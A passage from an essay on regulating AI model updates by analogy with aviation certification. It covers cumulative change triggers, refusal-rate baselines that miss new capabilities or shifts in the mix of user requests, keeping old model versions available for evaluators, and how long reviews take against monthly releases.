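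The manufacturers' objection applies here too. A provider that had corrected many small faults might reach the trigger and face an expensive evaluation because of its improvements. A regulator could let urgent fixes go ahead at once, as the aviation committee proposes for unsafe conditions, but still count them toward the total. Even if each of ten fixes to a safety classifier blocked something dangerous, together they could make a model refuse many harmless requests.

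### When capabilities and uses change

Engineers can measure a fuselage that is 40% longer against the old one, but an AI model may gain an ability that the first version lacked, leaving no earlier figure to compare. If an update lets a chatbot run code for hours without supervision, its refusal rate on the old test could stay at 95%. Comparing refusal rates would show no drift, although the model could now do much more damage when carrying out the requests it accepts.

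A model's risk can change even if its refusal rate doesn't. If a model answers 5% of dangerous requests but knows little about computer security, its answers may give an attacker nothing useful. If later updates make it an expert, answering the same 5% could help an attacker a great deal. A fixed baseline can therefore measure only changes in behaviour that the first evaluation covered, and a regulator would need a separate trigger for new abilities, tools and permitted uses.

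The mix of requests can also change while the model stays the same. Suppose a model refuses 99% of one kind of dangerous request and 80% of another. If the first kind makes up 90% of these requests, the overall refusal rate is 97.1%. If users shift until the two kinds are equally common, the rate falls to 89.5%. A provider that uses only its old test would miss the higher risk, while one that uses only a new test drawn from current use might blame the latest update for a change in what users ask.

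The provider would need both tests and a working copy of the first version. Running that version on the new requests would show how much of the difference came from changes to the model. The provider would therefore have to keep the old model available to evaluators after customers had stopped using it, as an investigation into harmful answers would also require.

### Review times and the pace of updates

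A long review is practical in aviation because each design stays in use for decades. Certification of the 737 MAX took just over five years. An AI provider that released versions as often as DeepSeek updates the model behind its alias would release more than 30 in that time.

A cumulative trigger can reduce the number of reviews, since small updates go ahead until their total reaches the limit. But each review has to finish before the updates reach the limit again. Suppose a provider releases an update every month, every third update meets the trigger, and a review takes three months. If the provider holds back all updates during the review, customers wait three months for improvements and fixes. If it keeps releasing them, the version under review will be three updates old when the reviewers finish, and the provider will already have met the trigger again. The model would always be under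 review, and the reviewers would never have approved the version people were using.

Automated tests could shorten the review to days for the behaviour they cover. The provider could also combine improvements into one release every few months and make only urgent fixes in between. That would slow the provider down, but evaluators would have time to examine each release before the next one, and customers would have time to run their own tests.
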